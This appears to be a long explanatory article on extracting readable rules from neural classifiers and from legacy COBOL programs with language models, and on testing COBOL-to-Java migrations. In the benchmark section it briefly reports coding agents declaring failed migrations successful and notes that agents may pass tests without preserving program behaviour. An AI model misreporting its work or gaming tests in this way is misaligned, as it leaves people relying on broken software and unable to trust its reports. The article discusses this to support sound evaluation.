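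The published figures imply that the scorecards agreed with the classifiers on about 90 percent of the messages the classifiers got right, and on a smaller share of those they got wrong. The rules would therefore be least reliable for a regulator who wants to know how a classifier goes wrong.

Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the scorecard's weights to the true answers instead of the classifier's verdicts. The scorecard still reproduced 63.7 percent of the classifier's errors, so most of these errors seem to come from the variables. If the network treats a harmless comment as hateful, the variable "hate" will be 1, and almost any sensible weights will then give the wrong verdict.

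### The cost of finding the shortest rule

A highly ranked variable can still add little, because variables such as "bad" and "worse" may be present for mostly the same messages. J-Miner ranks variables one at a time, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient set. Gao and colleagues prove that finding this set is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

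Their proof starts from the classic set cover problem. Given several groups of items, the task is to choose as few groups as possible that together include every item. Suppose a classifier labels messages 1 to 5 as spam and message 6 as ordinary, and no variable is present for message 6.

| Variable | Spam messages for which it is present |
|---|---|
| click | 1, 2, 3 |
| cash | 2, 3, 4 |
| prize | 4, 5 |

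A rule can match the classifier perfectly only if every spam message has at least one of the chosen variables, because a spam message with none of them looks identical to the ordinary one. Conversely, if the chosen variables cover all five spam messages, the rule "spam if any of these variables is present" is perfect. Finding the smallest perfect rule is therefore the same as finding the smallest cover, which here is "click" and "prize". Since any set-cover problem can take this form, a fast method for finding the smallest rule would also solve set cover.

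Small rules are easy to check exhaustively. The largest pool in the study had 6,550 variables, which form about 21 million pairs but more than 10⁴⁷ sets of 16. The best pairs found by exhaustive search had an average fidelity of 82.1 percent on the test messages, and J-Miner's top two variables did almost as well, at 81.1 percent. The researchers also proved that the smallest scorecard that matches the classifier on 90 percent of the messages used to build the rules has one variable for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. For 16 variables, nobody knows how far J-Miner's set is from the best possible one.

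### Misleading variable names

The message about *Twilight* contains neither "amazing" nor "worse". The network produced the reading "amazing" at the word "soooo". Literal matches were rare across the six tasks. When a variable was present, the message contained its name only 9.8 percent of the time, and only 1.5 percent of the time for toxic comments. Average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.6 percent, when the researchers ignored all the literal matches and refitted the scorecards, but it fell to 63.3 percent when they kept only the literal matches.

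A negative weight on "worse" applies to a pattern of activations that tends to make the model output "worse", and that pattern may occur in all sorts of messages. Readers will naturally mistake the weight for a penalty on unfavourable comparisons. "Not worse" is just as easy to misread, because it means only that the word did not appear in the readings. Gao and colleagues state that the names are labels for these readings and do not have their ordinary meanings.

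Another of their experiments shows that the Jacobian lens makes the rules look much more readable without making them more faithful. They repeated the process on four tasks without the lens's correction for differences between layers. Only 24 of the 64 selected variables then had names that were complete English words, compared with 63 of 64 with the correction. The other names included word fragments such as "erci" and "pekt" and pieces of Arabic and Chinese. Average fidelity was slightly higher without the correction, at 90.8 percent instead of 89.9.

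Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens can name only concepts that the model's vocabulary stores as a single unit, that it lists concepts without showing how they relate, and that they cannot make sense of some readings. They studied mainly large production models and do not know how well the approach carries over to small ones, which are the kind J-Miner used. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens as a linear approximation to the rest of the network. Its error grows with distance from the last layer, and in early layers the words lose their intended meaning. Avoiding those layers helps J-Miner, but a better approximation would still not turn "worse" into a condition that a person could check.

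This matters most to someone who wants to edit a rule, as Caruana's group could with the asthma term. Suppose a film site notices the negative weight on "dead" and sets it to zero so that zombie films aren't penalized. If the variable is mostly 1 for reviews that call a film dull, the edit will mainly change how those reviews are scored. The editor would first have to read many of the reviews for which the variable is 1 and work out what they have in common. Gao and colleagues did not test whether people who read the rules could predict a classifier's verdicts, which would show how much the names help people understand the classifier.

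### Testing the rules by deleting words

A scorecard could match the classifier by using variables that the classifier ignores. The same doubt applied to the probes of AlphaZero. To test this, Gao and colleagues took the variable that contributed most to each score and deleted the words in the message where it had appeared. If the variable had pushed the score up and the classifier also relied on it, the classifier's own score should fall. They compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random words.

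In one comment that the classifier called toxic, "hate" appeared at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words moved the classifier's score from 7.00 to −6.13 and reversed its verdict, while deleting "won" and "best" did not reverse it.

Most results were less dramatic. On average, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction after 61 percent of the targeted deletions and 48 percent of the random ones. The difference is statistically clear on all six tasks, so the rules do identify words that matter to the classifier. But the prediction failed in about four out of ten targeted deletions, even though these concerned the most important variable in the rule. The test excluded more than a third of the messages, some because the deletion would have removed at least half the words.

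Deleting a word can change several variables at once, as the researchers acknowledge, so the test cannot isolate the effect of any one. A stronger test would keep the text fixed and change the activations directly, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed parts of their addition network.

### Running the rule without the classifier

A machine cannot execute the scorecard without the original model, so the scorecard is not yet a fully explicit rule. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with 33 million weights, to predict the 16 variables directly from the text, and used the scorecard to turn those predictions into a verdict.

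The second network got all 16 variables right for only 18.4 percent of messages, and on average it got 3.7 of them wrong. Yet the combined system agreed with the classifier 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for the scorecard when it used the correct variables.

This is because the mistakes tended to favour the classifier's verdict. For the *Twilight* message, the second network dropped "amazing" and added seven more negative variables, which moved the real scorecard's total from −2.3 to −8.8. It had probably detected that the message was negative and added words that usually appear in negative messages. When the researchers also trained it to predict the classifier's verdict, fidelity rose to 93.3 percent, but its predictions of the variables got worse overall. On sarcasm, fidelity rose from 75.0 to 89.3 percent, even though it predicted the variables worst on that task.

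A similar problem affects concept bottleneck models, which have to pass every decision through a layer of named concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says such a model "leaks" when the layer carries information about the answer that the concept labels do not contain. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), one sign of leakage is that the model is more accurate than the true concepts should allow. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) adds that a model can leak even if it predicts the concepts accurately.

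Gao and colleagues treat the scorecard on the classifier's own activations as a description of its logic, and the standalone version as a test of how stable the rule is. A company that deployed the standalone version could still print the same 16 weights, but they would explain less than they appear to, because the second network would be making much of the decision. Using the scorecard does not reduce performance, since an equally small network that imitated the classifier directly, without a rule, had a fidelity of 92.8 percent.

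The researchers describe their rules as approximations that hold for one trained classifier and one kind of input. If the company fine-tunes the classifier again, it has to extract a new rule.

### RuleChef: patterns written by a language model

A language model can also write the rules. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses one to write regular expressions, which are exact patterns for matching text. One pattern finds court case numbers by looking for "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits. The finished rules run without the language model, and a person can see exactly what each pattern matches.

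The main task was to find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The language model wrote a first set of rules from examples, then proposed repairs based on where they failed. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of matches that are correct with the share of items found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Dates, quantities and codes | Names, places and other items defined by meaning |
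|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| Repeated repairs | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Repeated repairs, checked on separate examples | 83.5 | 44.4 |

Without the check, the repairs fitted the failures just shown to the language model and damaged rules that had worked. Even with the check, the patterns remained much weaker on items defined by meaning. J-Miner's comparison rules had the same limitation. Literal words worked well for catching spam but poorly for judging sentiment.

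People could also correct the rules by giving feedback in plain English. The rule for quantities wrongly matched case numbers such as 1432/03. After the researchers wrote one sentence telling the language model to exclude these, the score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. The score for demographic details, which received no feedback, fell by 2.7 points in the same round, a change within the variation between repeated runs.

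RuleChef's observation mode records another model's inputs and outputs and writes rules to reproduce them, using no other labels. Kovács and colleagues tried it on a language model that sorted bank customers' questions by topic. After 50 recorded answers, RuleChef had written 40 rules that covered about half of the test questions and were right on 96 percent of those. A bank could use the rules for that half and send the rest to the language model. The 96 percent measures accuracy instead of fidelity to the language model, but the model was right 98 percent of the time, so the two must be close. The remaining questions are presumably harder, and the rules don't show how the model answers them.

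### RLIE: weighing rules written in plain language

*RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules in ordinary sentences, such as that headlines presenting a surprising outcome provoke curiosity. The language model then applies each rule separately to each text, giving 1 if the rule points to a positive answer, −1 if it points to a negative one and 0 if it does not apply. Logistic regression, which learns the same kind of scorecard as J-Miner's, finds a weight for each rule. The language model then reads the texts that the scorecard got most badly wrong and suggests new rules. The final set has at most ten rules. RLIE learns from true answers, so it does not describe any existing model.

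Once they had the rules, Yang and colleagues compared the scorecard with asking the language model to weigh everything up itself. These are the averages over six tasks, including spotting fake reviews and predicting which of two tweets people will share more, using DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Who makes the final decision | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scorecard | 73.5% |
| Language model, given the rules | 70.8% |
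| Language model, given the rules and weights | 68.6% |
| Language model, given the rules, weights and scorecard's answer | 71.7% |

Giving the language model the weights made it less accurate, and it did worse than the scorecard even when it was given the scorecard's answer. With each of the three language models tested, the scorecard was best or tied for best on five of the six tasks. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at weighing evidence. Still, a scorecard needs very little computation to add up the weights, and it shows exactly how much each rule counted.

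RLIE's rules are easier to understand than J-Miner's variables but less exact than RuleChef's patterns, because a language model has to decide whether a headline presents a "surprising outcome". Its guess about the headline's popularity might influence that decision, which would be another form of leakage. People can check for this by judging which of the same headlines are surprising and comparing their answers with the language model's, but they can't do the same for "amazing" at the word "soooo". In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a small language model to reproduce a statistical model's estimates and explain them in prose. The explanations were just as fluent when the estimates were poor, which shows why such checks are worthwhile.

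## Recovering business rules from COBOL programs with language models

Language models can also recover rules from old software whose source code people still have but no longer understand. Much of this software is written in COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language), a programming language that first appeared in 1960, and runs mainly on mainframes, the large central computers of banks, insurers and governments.

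Estimates of how much COBOL is still in use differ widely. *What is COBOL modernization?* (Caballar and Stryker, 2025) gives 250 billion lines, while *CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 800 billion. The US Social Security Administration alone has over 60 million lines, according to *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software* (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and ProPublica reports that only a few programmers still understand the code's intricacies.

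### Why the rules are hard to see

Technical instructions surround the rules in a legacy system, and any surviving documentation is often out of date, as Cosentino, Cabot and colleagues (2013) note in *Extracting Business Rules from COBOL*. Micro Focus' *Extracting Business Rules* cites estimates that as much as 80 percent of a legacy application has little to do with business logic. Some code can never run, and a reader who doesn't notice this may record a rule the company stopped applying years ago.

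COBOL also separates data definitions from the instructions that use them, often putting the definitions in copybooks, which are files that many programs share. Even punctuation can matter. In *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), experts who reviewed artificial legacy code noted that real programs often end a conditional block with just a full stop, which easily leads to errors.

Suppose the bank's 1985 loan program contains the fragment below. The first part comes from a copybook, and the second part makes the decision.

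```
 05  AP-DEBT      PIC 9(7).
 05  AP-INC       PIC 9(7).
 05  AP-DTI-PCT   PIC 9(3).
 05  AP-JOB-MOS   PIC 9(3).
 05  AP-BR-NO     PIC 9(3).
 05  AP-APPL-DT   PIC 9(6).
 05  AP-DEC-CD    PIC X.

 2300-CHK-APP.
     COMPUTE AP-DTI-PCT = AP-DEBT * 100 / AP-INC.
     MOVE 'A' TO AP-DEC-CD.
     IF AP-DTI-PCT > 40 AND AP-JOB-MOS < 24
         MOVE 'R' TO AP-DEC-CD.
     IF AP-BR-NO = 17 AND AP-APPL-DT > 870331
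         MOVE 'R' TO AP-DEC-CD.
```

The program calculates debt payments as a percentage of income and sets the decision to "A" for approve. It changes this to "R" for refuse if the percentage is above 40 and the applicant has been in the job for less than 24 months. It also refuses applications from branch 17 dated after 31 March 1987.

That reading seems obvious, but it is wrong in two places because of the copybook. "PIC 9(3)" defines a whole number of up to three digits. COBOL drops decimals unless the programmer asks it to round, so 40.9 percent becomes 40 and passes the test. The date has only six digits, two of them for the year. The program stores 15 January 2000 as 000115, which is smaller than 870331, so the special case for branch 17 stopped working at the start of 2000. The rules that the program actually applies today are:

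- Refuse if debt payments are at least 41 percent of income and the applicant has held the job for less than 24 months.
- Refuse if the application comes from branch 17 and its date is between 1 April 1987 and 31 December 1999.
- Otherwise approve.

The code still does not show why branch 17 was an exception. The bank may have discovered fraud there, or moved the branch's loans to another system. The code also does not show whether anyone meant the exception to end in 2000. If the bank's new program stores years with four digits and copies the condition as written, it will again refuse everyone at branch 17.

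A language model might offer "fraud prevention" as the reason for a rule, but without other evidence this would be a guess. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) points out that conventional code analysis cannot determine whether a program does what the business intended, because that requires a specification to compare it with. For old programs, the specification may survive only in a memo or an employee's memory. Google Cloud's *Extract business rules* describes a tool that shows human reviewers each extracted rule beside its source code and lets them mark it as validated or obsolete.

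### Extraction without a language model

Before language models, researchers automated part of this work with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Static analysis traces the order in which instructions can run (control flow) and how values pass between variables (data flow).

The tool that Cosentino and colleagues developed at IBM France starts with a variable that matters to the business. It then uses program slicing to keep only the instructions that can affect that variable. For the decision code AP-DEC-CD, the slice would include the calculation, the two conditions and the three instructions that set the code. It would leave out the lines that open files and print letters.

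COBREX, a later tool from RISHA Lab, works in a similar way. It parses the program, maps which instruction can follow which, and collects the instructions and conditions relevant to each business variable. In one example, it extracts the steps that calculate the percentage of fuel saved.

Everything these tools return comes from the program, so they do not make up rules. But they return pieces of code and are not very good at distinguishing business rules from other logic. *A-COBREX* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to rules that involve several business variables and tested it on 27 programs. The extended method found 74 percent of the real rules (its recall), and 62 percent of the rules it extracted were real (its precision).

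COBRAIN gives a language model a few worked examples and asks it to extract and summarise the rules. *LLM Vs Rule-Based* (Chiranjeevi and Chimalakonda, 2025) compared it with COBREX in two ways. The first used COBREX's output as the standard, much as fidelity measures agreement with an opaque model's output. COBRAIN had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.746, so all its rules matched COBREX's, but it missed about a quarter of the rules COBREX found. The second used a list of rules that people had compiled. COBRAIN had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for COBREX.

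If COBRAIN returned only rules that COBREX had also found, it found no real rule that COBREX missed. Assuming both comparisons used the same programs and the same standard for a match, its higher F1 score must come from the language model leaving out more of COBREX's false rules.

In a separate study, over 80 percent of the 28 participants found COBRAIN's rules easier to understand. This is useful for documentation, but a rule can be just as easy to understand when it is missing a condition.

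### Kalohia's pipeline

Kalohia (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I*, combines static analysis with a language model. The pipeline handles COBOL and PL/I, an IBM language from the 1960s, and has six main steps:

1. **Parse the code.** A conventional parser identifies the parts of each program and traces its control flow and data flow.
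2. **Give the language model structured facts.** These include which other programs the code calls, which databases it uses and how values move between fields.
3. **Require a fixed format.** The model must fill in set fields for items such as inputs, business rules and exceptions. Separate requests cover separate tasks, with about four requests per program.
4. **Check the references.** Ordinary software confirms that the required fields are present and that every program, paragraph and variable the model names exists in the parsed code.
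5. **Link each rule to its lines.** A reviewer can go straight from a rule to the code that supports it.
6. **Have people review the result.** Analysts accept or edit each item, and their corrections become examples or glossary entries for later runs.

For the loan fragment, the fourth step would reject a rule that cites a variable for the applicant's age, because the program has no such variable. It would accept the incorrect rule "refuse if AP-DTI-PCT is 40 or more", because that variable exists. A reviewer who followed the link would see "> 40" and could correct the rule. The error in the branch 17 rule is harder to catch, because the reviewer would also have to look up the date's definition and realise what happened in 2000.

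Kalohia reports that informal trials with a language model alone produced more invented content, cost more and covered less of the programs' structure, but gives no figures. Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that adding facts from the parser helps. Before a model summarises a section of code, their system gives it the relevant data definitions with plain-language explanations. With this system, a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 4 percent higher for accuracy and 8 percent higher for completeness than the 235-billion-parameter model a company was already using. The training may account for some of the improvement. A bank can also run a small model on its own computers, which keeps its code private.

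### What the 93 percent figure measures

Kalohia tested the pipeline on 3.4 million lines of code from the financial industry. Specialists helped choose 158 of the 881 programs, which were of different types and included some very complex ones. The reference set contained 984 business rules. Two specialists judged a sample of the extracted rules, and a third settled disagreements.

The main result is 93 percent, but the paper describes it in two ways. The abstract calls it "agreement with expert-authored business rules", which could mean that the pipeline found 93 percent of the experts' rules. The evaluation calls it precision, which would mean that 93 percent of the rules the pipeline returned were correct. The paper lists recall among its measures but does not report a value for it.

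It matters whether the 93 percent is precision or recall. If the pipeline returned 700 rules and 651 were correct, its precision would be 93 percent, but it would have found only 66 percent of the 984 reference rules, assuming each correct rule matched a different one. If 93 percent were the recall, the pipeline would still have missed about 69 rules.

The reference set may also be incomplete. It contains only about six rules for each sampled program, although programs in the portfolio average nearly 3,900 lines. The experts may have listed only the most important rules, in which case the pipeline could miss many smaller ones without lowering its score.

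The paper also compares the pipeline with manual analysis of the whole portfolio. These are the totals for the four types of code it covers:

| | Manual analysis | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 5,492 | 5,950 |
| Hours | 10,886 | 3,320 |
| Lines per hour | about 313 | 1,000 to 1,043 |

The pipeline made about 8 percent more errors but took less than a third of the time. The paper divides the errors by the number of lines, which makes the difference look negligible, at 0.02 percentage points. It does not define an error, so readers can't tell whether the 458 additional errors were wrong labels or missing rules.

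The speed figures are also less reliable than they appear. The manual pace is nearly identical for all four types of code, at 2,500 lines per eight-hour day, which suggests that it is a planning estimate rather than a measurement. The paper does not specify whether the pipeline's hours include the review it calls mandatory.

Kalohia works for EPAM, which offers the platform. An earlier article, *Using GenAI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL Code and PL/I* (Kalohia and Liubushak, 2025), reported 85 percent accuracy and the same 70 percent saving in effort, with 39 million lines of a manufacturer's PL/I as the example. A large saving is plausible, since even a draft with errors gives analysts a useful start, but an independent test would be much more convincing.

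### Missed rules

Kalohia names missing rules among the pipeline's main failures, along with missing data-flow links and rules assigned to the wrong part of the business. Missing rules are the most dangerous for a company replacing its software, because a reviewer who only checks the extracted rules against the code won't find them. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a telecom program whose translation ran without errors but had lost a fifteen-year-old exemption for suspended accounts.

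Ahmed and Galib report that their system found an average of 92.3 percent of the reference rules in eight invented programs, with a precision of 90.2 percent. It did worst on a fault-handling program, where it missed 3 of 13 rules. All three involved time limits inside nested conditions.

These programs were only 195 to 310 lines long, and one person wrote the reference lists with a language model's help. The lists contain 106 rules for about 2,000 lines of code, far more per line than Kalohia's reference set. On one program the system returned 25 rules when the list had 12, which lowered its precision there to 48 percent, although Ahmed and Galib considered the additional rules plausible. Both precision and recall depend heavily on what the list's author counts as a rule.

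In *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, Rosenbaum's team tested Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model, without a separate parser, on two real programs that calculate Medicare payments. They removed the comments and ran it three times on each program. On the larger program, which has 18,835 lines, Claude Code mentioned only 24 to 35 percent of the paragraphs, which are COBOL's named blocks of code. It found no rules in the main payment paragraph in any run. The total number of rules it found varied from 140 to 226 between runs on identical code.

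Some of the rules Claude did extract were incomplete. In the smaller program, one formula sets a payment rate if a bill lists more than 0 and fewer than 32 units of a service. Claude left out the "more than 0" condition, so a new program based on its rule would apply the rate even to a bill for no units. In an area with a wage index of 1, that rate is $98.19 + $44.72 = $142.91. Claude also got some dollar limits slightly wrong, such as $1,300 instead of $1,288.

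Rosenbaum is an executive at Swimm, which sells a competing product. Newer models are also probably better at this. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports substantial improvements in how OpenAI's latest models handle COBOL. Rosenbaum argues that a model that chooses what to read next is not guaranteed to visit every paragraph of the program. This is a good argument for using a parser, but not for reducing the language model's role in interpreting the code, because a short script could list every paragraph and prompt the model about each in turn.

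The same idea could help reviewers find missing rules. A parser can list every condition in a program, and reviewers can then look for conditions that aren't linked to any extracted rule. Each one must be technical, unreachable or part of a missed rule. Kalohia's measure of traceability instead counts the share of extracted rules that have a link to the code, which can be 100 percent even if the pipeline has missed half the rules.

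### Evidence for a fluent summary

A language model is itself opaque, so its summary of a program needs separate evidence that it is correct. The model's confidence is not enough, because a model can assign a high probability to every word of a summary that misinterprets the code. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining this confidence with two other checks. One compares summaries from different models, and the other asks a language model to look for parts of the code that the summary leaves out.

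They tested the confidence and coverage checks, but not the comparison between models, on summaries of a public COBOL credit card application. The paper describes 100 pieces of code, but its results table covers only 30. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 summaries with high combined scores and 6 of the other 13. The coverage check found omissions in 8 summaries, and the experts confirmed these omissions. They included error handling, unusual cases and validation rules, which a replacement program would need.

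The checks help decide what to review first, but one high-scoring summary was still unacceptable. Agreement between models would not prove a summary correct either, because they can make the same mistake. For example, several models might all translate "AP-APPL-DT > 870331" as "after March 1987" without accounting for the two-digit year. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect an error shared by all the models, including the judge.

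Another check is to change the code without changing its meaning. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2026) presents a way to do this for translation and suggests it would also work for explanations. If renaming a variable made the model describe the branch 17 rule differently, at least one description could be wrong, and a person should look at the code.

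The bank can also test a rule by running the old program. For example, the bank could enter a branch 17 application dated June 2005 for someone with little debt and ten years in the same job. The careless version of the rule predicts a refusal, but the program approves the loan.

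## Replacing an old program and testing that the new one behaves the same

A list of rules recovered from old code can be missing a rule without anyone noticing. If the replacement program also lacks that rule, it will eventually give a different answer from the old program. Testers can look for that difference before customers find it, which is called testing for behavioural equivalence.

### The old program as the answer key

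To test ordinary software, somebody has to work out the right output for each test. A company replacing a program can get those outputs by running the old one. Testers give both programs the same input. If the outputs differ, the new program is wrong unless somebody has approved the change. TREPAN similarly used its neural network to label as many invented patients as were needed.

The input to the bank's loan program includes the application, the date, and whatever the program reads from files and databases. The output includes the decision, the records the program writes, and its requests to other programs.

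This answer key also contains the old program's mistakes, some of which people now depend on. At American Express, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, call such cases "broken-as-usual". They advise copying the program with its faults first and improving it once people trust the copy. That order makes sense because if a team corrects faults while translating, it can't easily tell whether a difference between outputs is a correction or a new mistake.

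### How a cent goes missing

COBOL uses decimal arithmetic by default, as Tom's Hardware points out, while many other languages use floating-point numbers, which usually store fractions in binary to about 16 significant digits. Suppose the bank's program divides a charge into three equal payments, stores the payment to two decimal places, and multiplies it by three to get the total. For a charge of $10.00, the payment is 3.33 and the total is 9.99. Ordinary floating-point code stores the payment as 3.3333333333333335 and returns a total of exactly 10.

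The second total looks better, but the bank's other systems may depend on the total being 9.99. A translator who knows about this problem might use decimals and still get it wrong by rounding the payment where the COBOL drops the extra digits. The table shows the total of the three payments.

| How the program stores one payment | $9.00 charge | $10.00 charge | $20.00 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimals, extra digits dropped (COBOL) | 9.00 | 9.99 | 19.98 |
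| Two decimals, rounded to the nearest cent | 9.00 | 9.99 | 20.01 |
| Floating point | 9.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |

Both translations pass a test with a $9.00 charge, and only the floating-point one fails a test with a $10.00 charge. The calculation contains no conditions, so tests can run every line and still miss both faults.

### Three benchmarks with very different scores

*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, April 2026) tested 12 combinations of language model and coding agent on hundreds of tasks in old programming languages, nearly half of which involve COBOL. The best combination passed 42.5 percent of the tasks, and in 97 percent of failures the agent treated its work as successful. In one payroll task, an agent deducted $275 for health insurance instead of $125. The program ran without an error message, so the agent moved on.

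The benchmark comes from Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid. In the four comparisons Factory published, Droid beat the model maker's own agent by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points when both used the same model. Those leads are small for a test that Factory designed itself.

OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published on October 19, 2026, reports a much higher score of 97.9 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol on COBOL migration, which tests whether a model can move an existing program to another language while preserving its behaviour. The company warns that experts must still review the result.

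Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) also has models rewrite complete programs. They translate each of 30 programs in modern languages into four others, and 10 COBOL programs into Java. As of October 29, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol had 65.1. A separate check gives a score of zero to any submission that just runs the original program, since it would behave the same without replacing anything.

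These figures differ partly because of how attempts are scored. In the payroll task, 24 of the 29 hidden tests still passed. Factory counted the attempt as a failure, whereas Vals AI, which reports the average share of hidden tests passed, would have given it 83 percent. The average can therefore be high even when almost no program passes every test. According to Vals AI, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to pass every test on any of the 120 migrations between modern languages, and it did so on six.

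The tasks also differ. *Legacy-Bench* mixes migration with fixing bugs and writing new code, and agents passed about four times as many of the bug-fixing tasks as of the migrations. Its results are also old. GPT-5.4 passed about 41 percent of the *Legacy-Bench* tasks in April and scores 35.0 percent on the Vals AI test, roughly half the current best score on that test.

None of this explains why GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9 percent on one test of migration and 65.1 on another. Vals AI's figures contain a clue. Its overall score gives each of the 40 programs equal weight, so anyone can work out the COBOL part:

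COBOL score = 4 × overall score − 3 × score on modern languages

For GPT-6.1 Sol, this gives 4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5 = 70.0 percent. But 17 of the 20 top-ranked models score between 68 and 70 percent, even though their scores on modern languages range from 36 to 70. The other three score almost exactly 60, 60 and 40. The most likely explanation is that most models got nearly everything right on seven of the ten COBOL programs and nothing on the other three. Since strong and weak models reach the same limit, the cause may well be the tests or the grading.

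Vals AI has since replaced this version with a new one that uses revised test suites and a different agent program. Until results from the two versions are compared, the 70 percent figure is poor evidence of how well the best models translate COBOL and does little to contradict OpenAI's result.

### The Locksmith Loop

A company replacing its own program needs tests of that program and cannot rely on a benchmark score. *FreshBrew* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that migrate Java code, argues that passing tests is not enough, because agents may find ways to pass them without preserving what the program does. When there is no formal specification, it recommends tests that cover as much of the code as possible.

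Old programs often lack such tests. Ferenczi and colleagues generate them with a method they call the Locksmith Loop. Its main measure is branch coverage. A branch is one of the paths a condition in the code can select, and branch coverage is the share of branches that at least one test follows.

1. **Make both programs runnable.** Conventional software translates the COBOL into Java. The team replaces files, databases and other outside programs with stand-ins whose replies it controls, so both versions run on an ordinary computer.
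2. **Search for inputs.** Six search methods vary the input records and the stand-ins' replies to find new branches. They stop when two rounds in a row find none.
3. **Force a way in.** An AI agent proposes a change that opens a COBOL paragraph the search could not reach. The change may fix the value that a database returns, or call the paragraph directly. The loop makes the same change to both programs and keeps it only if it adds coverage and the programs still agree.
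4. **Search again.** The newly opened code may lead to further branches.

Testing every combination of inputs is rarely possible. Ten fields with five possible values each have 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million. One of the six methods only ensures that every *pair* of values from two different fields occurs together in some test. Any two fields have 25 such pairs, and each test covers one pair for every two fields, so a few dozen tests can be enough. This works well for a condition that depends on two fields, such as "the account is closed and the balance is negative".

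Another method learns which values tend to reveal new branches. It chooses the value *a* with the highest

x̄ₐ + c √(ln *t* / *n*ₐ)

Here x̄ₐ is the average reward from using the value, based on the new branches found, *n*ₐ is the number of times the method has used it, and *t* is the number of choices so far. The constant *c* sets how strongly the method favours values it has rarely used. Suppose *c* is 1 and *t* is 100. A value with an average reward of 0.2 over 50 uses scores 0.50, while one with an average of 0.1 over 4 uses scores 1.17. The method picks the second because four uses are too few to rule it out.

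After each test, ordinary software compares which paragraphs of code ran, which requests the two programs made to outside systems and in what order, and their final values. The AI agent can repair the translation software when the results differ, but it does not judge whether they match. This restriction is sensible because agents on *Legacy-Bench* often wrongly believed they had succeeded.

| Program | Lines | Paragraphs reached | Branches followed |
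|---|---|---|---|
| Public sample program 1 | 430 | 16 of 16 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
| Public sample program 2 | 924 | 24 of 25 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
| Internal program, similar to one in production | 4,114 | 135 of 142 | 397 of 432 (91.9%) |

On the internal program, searching for inputs reached 110 paragraphs, and forced changes made the other 25 reachable. All six search methods stalled within two or three branches of one another, which suggests that a better one would not have helped much. Ferenczi and colleagues call the coverage of both public programs nearly complete, but on the second program this is true only of paragraph coverage.

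The Java version agreed with the COBOL on all 166 tests of the internal program. This is limited evidence that the two behave the same, because the loop repaired the translation whenever a test failed and accepted only tests on which the programs agreed. Forcing a COBOL paragraph to run can also put the program into a state that real data never produces, so agreement in such a state is weaker evidence than agreement on ordinary inputs.

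### Planting faults to test the tests

A follow-up in October 2026, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, dealt with both problems. Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues used a 33,429-line program and required every test to start at the program's normal entry point.

To reach a branch, the system first finds values that trigger the branch when its COBOL paragraph runs alone. It then looks for a state of an earlier paragraph that would produce those values, and repeats this step back to the start of the program. Each test also includes a recorded sequence of replies, typically more than 200, from databases and other outside systems. A test counts only if the complete program runs successfully from the start and behaves identically on a second run.

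The team stopped at 849 tests, which covered 78.1 percent of the branches and 95.7 percent of the paragraphs. The first 50 tests covered 47.8 percent of the branches. The comparison led to 61 repairs to the Java code, after which the two versions agreed on every test.

The researchers then planted 450 faults in the Java, one at a time, to see how many the tests would expose. They caught 214, or 47.6 percent. These are some of the results for faults in code that the tests reached:

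| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Deleted instruction to write a record | 43 of 43 |
| Deleted call to a paragraph | 40 of 40 |
| Reversed condition | 39 of 42 |
| Deleted assignment of a value | 26 of 38 |
| Changed comparison, such as "greater than" | 22 of 43 |
| "And" swapped with "or" | 13 of 45 |
| Changed precision or rounding | 0 of 35 |

The bank's rule illustrates the pattern. It refuses an application if debt is high *and* job tenure is short. If a translator writes "or" by mistake, the two programs give different results only for applicants who meet exactly one of the conditions. Tests that use only applicants who meet both or neither can run both branches and still miss the fault. A rounding fault is even harder to catch because it may appear only with a particular amount, as with the $9.00 charge.

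Of 32 sampled planted faults that the tests missed, 6 did not change the program's behaviour, and the other 26 could be detected only with inputs that none of the relevant tests contained. The researchers suggest choosing more inputs at the boundaries between cases. They also want to compare the contents of individual fields, since the current method checks that a program made a request to an outside system but often doesn't check the data it sent. The tests cover only runs that ended successfully, so they don't test how the program handles errors.

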